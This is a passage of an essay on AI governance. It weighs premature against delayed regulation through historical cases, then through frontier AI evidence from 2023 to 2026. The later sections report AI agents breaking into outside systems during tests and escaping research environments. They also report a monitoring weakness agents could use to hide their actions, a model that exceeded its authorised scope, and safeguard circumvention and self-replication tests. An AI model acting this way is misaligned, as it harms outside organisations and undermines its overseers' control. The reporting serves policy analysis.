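In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, because record companies feared that digital tape would let anyone make perfect copies of their music. Makers of digital recorders had to pay a royalty, generally 2 per cent of the machine's wholesale price, and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, uses the Act as a warning against regulating ahead of events. It argues that the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once, and that the same government did better by leaving the early internet alone.

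Few people bought the recorders, so the royalties were disappointingly small. Listeners copied music onto their computers as MP3 files instead. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia was selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player, without paying the royalty or installing the copying controls, and the record industry sued. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), a federal appeals court held that the Rio was a computer peripheral, not a digital audio recording device under the Act, so the law did not cover it. The court held that the law did not cover the computer's hard drive either.

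Waiting would have helped a little. By 1995 industry executives had declared one of the new tape formats dead, and Congress might not have bothered with a law. But if Congress had acted in 1995, it would still have known nothing about the Rio. The Act's more serious fault was defining its scope by a type of machine.

If the Act had covered anything that could copy music, Congress would have imposed a royalty and copying controls on every personal computer. The narrow wording made the law useless, but it also limited the harm it did. So the Act is good evidence that a premature rule can be futile, but weak evidence that such rules do much damage.

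### Implants and the fear of lawsuits

Medical implants are a far more expensive case, although no legislature had made a new rule. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Surgeons liked the product at first, but several years later they found that it was breaking into fragments and that patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant.

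The 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials to the makers of any permanent implant, and other large suppliers left the market too. In a survey from the time, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

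Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were the focus of the litigation, to measure the effect on other implants. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline was simply due to lower demand from patients.

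They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not subtract the benefit of any injuries avoided, and it relies partly on another study's estimates of what new devices are worth.

Gans cites this research to show that uncertainty over AI regulation could discourage innovation, and attributes the fall to a possible extension of product liability. But the law had not changed. Long-standing court doctrines protected suppliers of raw materials, as DuPont's victories suggest, and the damage came from the cost of proving this hundreds of times. The fault lay in the design of the legal system, which exposed a company to large costs over a product that earned it almost nothing, so the company's safest course was to leave the market.

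In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. It never rose above its earlier trend to make up for the lost years, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that liability on average encourages invention, because firms facing more liability also look for safer designs. The implant case therefore does not show that liability usually discourages invention. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over one kind of device reduced launches of new devices of that kind but did not slow the firms' patenting. The lawsuits also seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

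### Apps and data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gave people more control over their personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The number on offer fell by almost a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps and why developers launch them to estimate that the regulation will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent.

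Janßen and colleagues counted the new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch, and found that the number of these successes fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. An expensive rule would deter only the failures if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed. When nobody can predict this, a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes close to half of the successes.

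In *Response*, Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) say they think most of the apps disappeared for another reason. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and then began its first large removal of outdated ones. In late March 2018, almost two months before the regulation took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps both before and after. Downloads from the stores rose by about 16 per cent during 2018.

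This objection is convincing for the apps that were removed but weaker for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Something else might have slowed both stores, such as a market that was already full. The regulation applies to companies anywhere that handle Europeans' data, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers, though, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The regulation probably deterred some developers, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

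Whatever the true cost, it is poor evidence against early rules, because the EU was regulating an established business. By 2018 more than two thirds of app revenue came from advertising, much of which relied on personal data. Developers mostly complained of administrative work, and some mentioned legal advice and data protection officers. Small developers can pay for these less easily than large ones, but the EU could have reduced the burden on them without waiting another year. Janßen and colleagues also leave out the value of better privacy, so their study cannot show whether the regulation was a mistake overall.

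### Nuclear power

Critics of precaution often treat the regulation of nuclear power as its worst error. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom nuclear power could have saved. This estimate depends on how many more reactors companies would have built under lighter rules, which the two sides dispute.

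American reactor construction began to decline well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, although public fear after the accident is usually blamed for stopping it. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters expected. The companies also cut back on coal plants, but they cut back more on reactors because reactors cost more to build.

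These dates refute the story about the accident, but rising costs may still be partly the result of regulation, because safety requirements affect what a reactor costs and how long it takes to build. Hansen and Tickner do not compare similar reactors built under different rules, which would be necessary to separate the effect of regulation from other causes.

Regulators did not know how strict to be, even with reactors already running. A 1975 study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year of operation. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. It is hard to say whether regulators acted too soon or wrote poor rules, because much of the trouble came from the technology itself. If a reactor takes a decade to build, a new requirement halfway through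 construction is expensive whether the technology is new or mature. This is why Collingridge counted long lead times among the signs of an inflexible technology.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of fourteen hazards, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. In 1931, Britain ordered asbestos factories to control their dust, but the order did not protect the builders and insulation workers who handled the finished material. Around 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and Britain banned the last type in 1999.

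The Dutch government later estimated that asbestos would cause 52,600 victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030 and cost about €30 billion. It estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of those people and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. These figures leave out the extra cost of using other materials from 1965 onward, but that cost would have had to be enormous to outweigh the benefits of an earlier ban.

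Even the 1965 ban would have come too late for about a third of the victims, many of whom had already breathed in the fibres. In the version of the worked example with entrenchment, a late rule prevented only 80 per cent of the later harm because users had come to depend on the technology. With asbestos, the delay between exposure and death had a similar effect. By the time enough people had died to prove the danger, a generation of workers had inhaled the dust that would kill them over the next thirty years, so insisting on that proof meant accepting most of the later deaths.

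Leaded petrol was easier to correct. American refiners began selling it in the 1920s, and the United States finally banned it for road use in 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as refiners removed lead from fuel. Children who had already lost IQ points did not regain them, but each new group of children benefited almost immediately. Each year of delay therefore added roughly one year of harm, as in the original version of the worked example.

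Britain's 1931 order also shows that a late rule can follow an early one. Britain had regulated asbestos for more than sixty years when it imposed the ban. The early order was badly designed because it covered factories but left out the much larger number of people who worked with asbestos elsewhere, and its existence may have made the problem look solved.

### Counting false alarms

All fourteen cases in the 2001 study were what its editors call false negatives, in which governments had a warning and failed to act on it. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with a review published in the agency's second volume in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody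 had called false alarms.

They accepted a case only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four passed:

| Case | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Planted extra corn, expecting the disease to return |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Tried to vaccinate the whole population |
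| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label |
| Food irradiation | Was slow to allow it |

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and the science was still unsettled in another third. In most of the others, no government had acted on the alarm, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or action against one risk had created another.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation have often chosen bad examples. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles complaining of overregulation, so 4 out of 88 measures how often those complaints held up, not how often precautionary rules proved unnecessary. Measuring the latter would require a list of all such rules.

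The criteria also favour regulators. Unsettled cases do not count as false alarms, though some of these risks may turn out not to exist. If half of them turned out not to exist, and governments had regulated them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 19, more than a fifth of the list. The count also leaves out rules that were much too strict for a small but real danger. For example, Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The research programme they cite also found that most forests were not known to have been damaged, so a critic could accept that the risk was real and still think the controls cost too much.

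Of the four confirmed cases, only food irradiation involved holding back a new technology. The list would not include the Audio Home Recording Act or the GDPR, because unauthorised copying and misuse of personal data do happen.

The swine flu case is still useful because officials considered an option that would have let them wait. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion, so if vaccination could prevent a similar loss, the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. Forty million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine led to some deaths.

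One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Production, which was urgent, could then have started without committing the government to injecting millions of people, which could not be undone. The official in charge thought distribution would take too long, with some reason, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. A stockpile would still have been a real option, though it would have lost value quickly once people began to fall ill. The committee's minutes show no substantial discussion of the idea.

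American regulators handled nitrites in cured meat better. In the late 1970s they considered a ban because nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the compounds. Critics still call this a health scare, but the rule cost little and would have done little damage if the fear had been groundless.

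### What the record leaves out

The Agency's first volume looked back at hazards whose harm was already well known. Nearly every such hazard had an early warning, because somebody usually suspects a danger before others prove it. Deciding whether governments should act on warnings also requires counting the warnings that proved wrong. Suppose scientists raise 200 alarms and 20 prove correct. A book about fourteen of those 20 would show governments ignoring good advice every time, but a government that acted on all 200 would be wrong nine times out of ten.

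An alarm that is right one time in ten can still justify some action. In the original worked example, at a probability of 0.1, parliament should act now if the rule's sunk cost is below about 5.6. The testing bill would cost 100, but 5.6 might pay for monitoring or a duty to report. Hindsight therefore exaggerates the case for expensive early rules much more than the case for cheap ones.

Early rules that worked are also hard to see, because the harm they prevented never happened. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) included some successes to try to correct for this. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the report has five stories in which people benefited from a quick response to a warning. Neither five chosen successes nor fourteen chosen failures can show how often early action works.

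The loss from a product that a rule prevented is harder to identify than a patient's injury from a broken implant, because nobody knows what an engineer would have invented if the polymer had been available. The studies of implants and apps are valuable because they estimate such losses. Galasso and Luo could compare implants with other medical devices, while Janßen and colleagues had to compare the app market before and after the regulation. Rules that discourage a whole industry from the beginning, as critics say of nuclear power, may leave neither an unaffected group nor an earlier period for comparison.

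The Agency thinks political debate is biased against prevention, because the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are more diffuse and arrive later. This is true of asbestos, where manufacturers knew what a ban would cost them and most future victims did not know they were ill. It is less true when regulation prevents an invention, because that loss is as diffuse as the harm from pollution. Companies complain about compliance costs, but they have less reason to speak up for products that their future rivals might have made.

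### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and they restricted their own work before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of containment.

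The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Few regulators have loosened a safety regime so quickly. The NIH could do so partly because the rules were conditions on research grants, which it could revise itself. Congress had considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, so there was no statute to repeal. The guidelines also ranked experiments by risk, so officials could move one kind of work down a level without revising the whole system.

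The restrictions also let researchers keep learning about the risks. In 1977 specialists reviewed the standard laboratory strain of gut bacteria and concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then ran an experiment that a complete ban would have prevented. In a high-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into such bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself, which showed that a ban was unnecessary.

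Finally, hardly anyone gained from keeping the rules strict. The restricted scientists were expert and well organised, and wanted their freedom back. This is somewhat troubling because the people who judged the danger to be small were often those who wanted to do the work. The later record supports their judgement, but the same arrangement could have led to the relaxation of a rule that was needed.

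Other mistakes lasted much longer:

| Case | From | Correction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict guidelines on recombinant DNA | 1976 | First major relaxation, 1979 | 3 |
| Lawsuits against implant suppliers | 1990 | Exemption by Congress, 1998 | 8 |
| Warning label on saccharin | 1977 | Repeal, 2000 | 23 |
| Use of asbestos in the Netherlands | 1965 | Ban, 1993 | 28 |

Four cases are too few to show that premature rules are easier to correct than delayed ones, and the saccharin label may be a counterexample. It lasted for 23 years partly because it did so little damage that few people had reason to fight it. The implant problem was more urgent, and well-organised manufacturers could explain to Congress exactly what they needed. People who would later fall ill from asbestos could not organise because they did not yet know they would be affected.

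### What carries over to frontier AI

The trouble with the Audio Home Recording Act could easily recur with AI. A law that covers AI models above some amount of training computation defines its scope by a technical feature, much as the Act did by type of recorder. If developers build equally capable models with less computation, the law will not cover them. A rule with a wider scope could do more damage than the Act did, because AI models, like personal computers, have many uses unrelated to the one that worries lawmakers.

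The implant case is relevant where one company supplies many industries, and Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a natural setting for it. A frontier developer that earned little from hospitals and feared ruinous lawsuits might stop serving them, and small medical firms with products built on its model would lose their supplier. But a developer has more control than DuPont had over whether its product causes harm. It designs the model's behaviour, can test it on medical questions and, if it hosts the model, can see how customers use it. An exemption as broad as the one Congress gave polymer makers would therefore excuse a company that could have prevented the harm.

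The evidence on apps is less relevant to frontier developers, who need vast sums for computing alone. A legal bill that ends a hobbyist's project would hardly affect them. The evidence becomes relevant if a rule also covers the thousands of smaller companies that build products on frontier models. Nobody can predict which of those products will succeed, so burdening all of them would probably remove some good ones.

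Changing requirements should do less damage to frontier AI than they did to nuclear power. Developers train a new model in months, and existing data centres can run models that meet the new rules. The exception would be a rule that limited the data centres themselves, because they are large, slow to build and hard to use for anything else.

Harm from AI misuse often appears sooner than harm from asbestos. Victims of fraud or computer intrusion often find out within days or weeks, so regulators need not wait thirty years for evidence. Other effects could take much longer to prove, such as the effect on children's learning when software does their homework. Published model weights resemble asbestos already installed in buildings because a ban would leave existing copies in place, but governments can find and strip a building more easily than they can find and delete every copy of a model.

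The recombinant DNA guidelines are the most attractive precedent but the hardest to repeat. One public agency paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its money, whereas private investors finance frontier AI. Gene splicing had almost no commercial users in 1976, while millions of people already rely on AI models. Laboratories could test one standard strain of bacteria and use the result for years, but AI developers keep replacing the models they have tested. Established AI developers might also defend a strict rule because they could profit from keeping new rivals out, and the guidelines never had such defenders.

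Two parts of the precedent do not depend on these conditions. A legislature can let an agency move AI models between levels of restriction as evidence arrives, without passing a new law each time. It can also let researchers study, under containment, the abilities it keeps off the market.

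## What has been learned and what has become entrenched in frontier AI since 2023

Suppose that in late 2023 parliament had postponed the testing bill for three years to learn more. By December 2026, legislators would know far more about what AI models can do, but not much more about how often people use those abilities to cause harm. They would also face a much larger industry, parts of which spent heavily on the American elections in November.

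### What the tests found

Most of what governments have learned comes from testing models directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The table gives the success rates of the best models on three kinds of task.

| Task | Earlier models | Later models |
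|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

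For computer intrusion, waiting has worked roughly as the worked example assumes. A parliament drafting the bill today would know that models have this ability, that testers can measure it and that it is growing fast. That knowledge exists because a government paid specialists to build the tests and developers gave them models to test, not just because time passed.

AISI's work on safeguards shows that an early pass mark could have become badly outdated. Its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. A pass mark based on the older model would have been far too low for the newer one. But a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards would have kept every system AISI tested off the market, because AISI found a way around the safeguards of each one.

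### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Knowledge about biological weapons has advanced less evenly. AISI asked models and people with relevant doctorates more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The people scored 38 per cent, and models passed that level in early 2024. AISI also asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet.

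An AI model that can write a laboratory protocol may not help a novice carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

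The people with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. So few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling in that number.

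The trial still shows that a model that outscores biologists on AISI's written tests can't necessarily turn a beginner into a biologist, which a legislator could easily assume from the tests alone. This kind of evidence also arrives slowly. The novices worked between June and August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared since.

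### Tests that models outgrow

METR, a non-profit whose method AISI borrowed for its cyber trend, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR tested in 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it can give only a lower limit for the models that most concern legislators.

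Other tests have stopped being useful in much the same way. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to stay hard for years. The best model solved about 5 per cent of it in July 2025 and 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch had to publish a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all the FrontierMath tiers. If parliament had written this test into a law in 2025, the law would have needed a new test within about a year, and some of the official answers would have been wrong.

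A test can also understate what a model will do later, because developers and customers add *scaffolds*, software that lets a model use tools or divide a job into steps. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent. A model that passes the testing bill's tests in January may therefore fail them in December, even if nobody has retrained it.

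A finding about one model may not apply to the next, which lowers the value of waiting. The earlier versions of the worked example leave this out. Suppose parliament has a 0.6 chance of learning during period 1 whether today's models pose a serious risk, but the finding has only a 0.5 chance of still applying to the models on sale in period 2. If it doesn't apply, parliament is back at its original estimate and gains nothing from having waited. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 = 18, slightly less than the 20 from acting now. If every finding carried over, waiting would be worth 36.

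A trend should apply to future models better than a finding about one model does. Legislators in 2023 could not have said how fast models would improve at hacking, but today they can at least give a range. However, AISI cautions against reading its report as a forecast, and five months after publication, recent models had already exceeded its cyber trend.

Some of what is being learned is also no longer public. AISI's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September,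 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may be learning a great deal from the center's research and the framework, but Congress and the public cannot use either while they remain unpublished.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Accidents in 2026 showed that AI models can gain unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity since July, and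 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

In December 2025, AISI wrote that there was not yet evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperforming on tests unless someone prompted them to. The 2026 incidents involved different behaviour, but they showed that agents can go beyond the limits their developer sets and affect people outside the company, even when nobody intends it. Laboratory tests had not settled whether this could happen.

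This was learning by doing, because the models of 2023 were not capable enough for anyone to discover the problem by watching them. The testing bill would also have missed it, since the bill requires tests before release and these agents were still in training or under test inside the companies that built them. So the bill would have been premature on this point if parliament had passed it in 2023, and a legislature drafting it now would have good reason to cover what developers do with unreleased models.

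However, learning this caused harm, some of it to organisations that had never agreed to take part. The knowledge is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

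### Investment has grown faster than dependence

The signs of entrenchment that Collingridge looked for, such as heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, have become much stronger since 2023. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. AI explains most of the growth, though some of the spending is for other purposes.

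Revenue has risen even faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, so they are less certain than the older ones.

Many people now use these products habitually. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. AISI reports that more than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social contact, and that customers increasingly trust agents with consequential jobs such as transferring assets.

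Businesses depend on AI less than one would expect from the investment figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the US Census Bureau's survey, had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of firms reported any effect on profits, the same share as before. A company that sees no effect on its profits could probably give up a particular model without much trouble.

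Whether it is already too late to regulate therefore depends on the kind of rule. If the testing bill delayed a new model by six months, customers would keep using the old one and the data centres would stay busy. A cap on the computing power used for training could leave some data centres underused, and their owners cannot recover the money they spent on them. Entrenchment has mainly made it harder to limit development, while a testing requirement for hosted models is probably not much harder to impose than it was in 2023.

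Published model weights are entrenched because a government cannot recall the copies. AISI cites outside data showing that downloadable models now trail the best private ones by four to eight months, a smaller gap than two years earlier. Unless the gap widens again, downloadable models will probably be able to do everything today's leading models can before the end of 2027. A government can still restrict next year's frontier models, but each year of delay adds to the copies it cannot recall.

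### Political money on both sides

Collingridge's account of entrenchment suggests that a profitable industry will organise against control, and part of the AI industry has done so. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in technology, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that a rival group, Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million in support of stricter oversight.

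Public First supported 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 won and two are in races still undecided. Leading the Future's higher win rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. The group also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary. But that victory led OpenAI's employees to object so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group.

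Money has thus not closed off AI regulation in the way that the lead industry's lobbying once delayed limits on leaded petrol. Voters have also turned against the industry, and in one exit poll two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Readers may still be wary of a pro-regulation campaign partly funded by an AI developer, since strict rules can favour established firms.

It is also easier to block a law than to pass one, because a group that wants no new law has to persuade far fewer people. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democrats in the Senate that meets in January. Even if all of them agreed on a bill, they would need four Republicans, and President Trump could still veto it.

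### Stopping a model after its release

If entrenchment were complete, nobody could have stopped a leading developer in 2026. In fact both a government and the developers themselves did so.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's two newest models, June | US Commerce Department | 18 days |
| Part of the training of OpenAI's latest models, August | OpenAI | Two weeks |
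| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | Shelved |

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched a few days earlier. Anthropic then took the models offline worldwide. A company working with the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), though Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

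The order showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn quickly, even when a company with billions in revenue objects. But it was an easy test because the models were only days old. Few customers had built anything on them, and those who had could return to older versions. Every new hosted model has an early period like this, even in a mature industry. A government that acts during that period avoids much of the entrenchment problem, but it has to act before it has learned much about the model.

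The department lifted its order on 30 June, but neither side explained what had changed in the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger had passed or the government had given in to pressure. The shutdown was costly for Anthropic, and critics complained that it gave Chinese developers of downloadable models time to catch up. Officials considering another such order will know that they would face immediate pressure to reverse it.

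OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that control is still possible, because the company chose when to stop and when to start again. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This shows that a developer can briefly halt its most valuable work without collapsing, but not that it would do so for long while its rivals carried on.

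OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI dropped a planned release because of a test result, as the testing bill would require. But OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself, and it can change its mind.

### California's veto and the law that followed

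In 2024, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

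Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He described the technology as "still in its infancy" and wanted a law based on evidence of how it was developing.

Two years later, some of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 look stronger than others. His demand for evidence was reasonable, since AISI had published little by then and the agent incidents were still two years away. His objection about smaller models has also held up fairly well, because downloadable models now trail the leading models by only months. But the bill allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold from 2027, so it was less rigid than Newsom implied.

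Later events have weakened his complaint about risky settings the most. In 2026, agents caused trouble in their developers' own test environments, which a law about hospitals or banks would not cover. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would at least have applied there.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. This is mainly a disclosure law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines frontier models by the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and adds a revenue test for companies. After waiting a year, California therefore had lighter duties for developers but no better way of deciding which models those duties should cover.

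A veto is legally easy to reverse, because the legislature can pass another bill. In practice, California got back only part of what it had given up. It still has no power to stop a dangerous release, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a state still deciding how to implement its disclosure law a year after passing it.

Nobody can know whether SB 1047 would have been a premature rule, because it never became law. Its sunk costs would probably have been modest, since most of the leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar safety plans and would have done much of the work anyway. Lawsuits were the larger risk to them, and as the implant case showed, fear of lawsuits can do damage even when the law is sound.

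### Europe moves its deadline

The European Union regulated AI early and then postponed part of its law. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and was to apply strict duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and education, from 2 August 2026. The duties were to cover AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the bodies writing the standards fell behind. An amending law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

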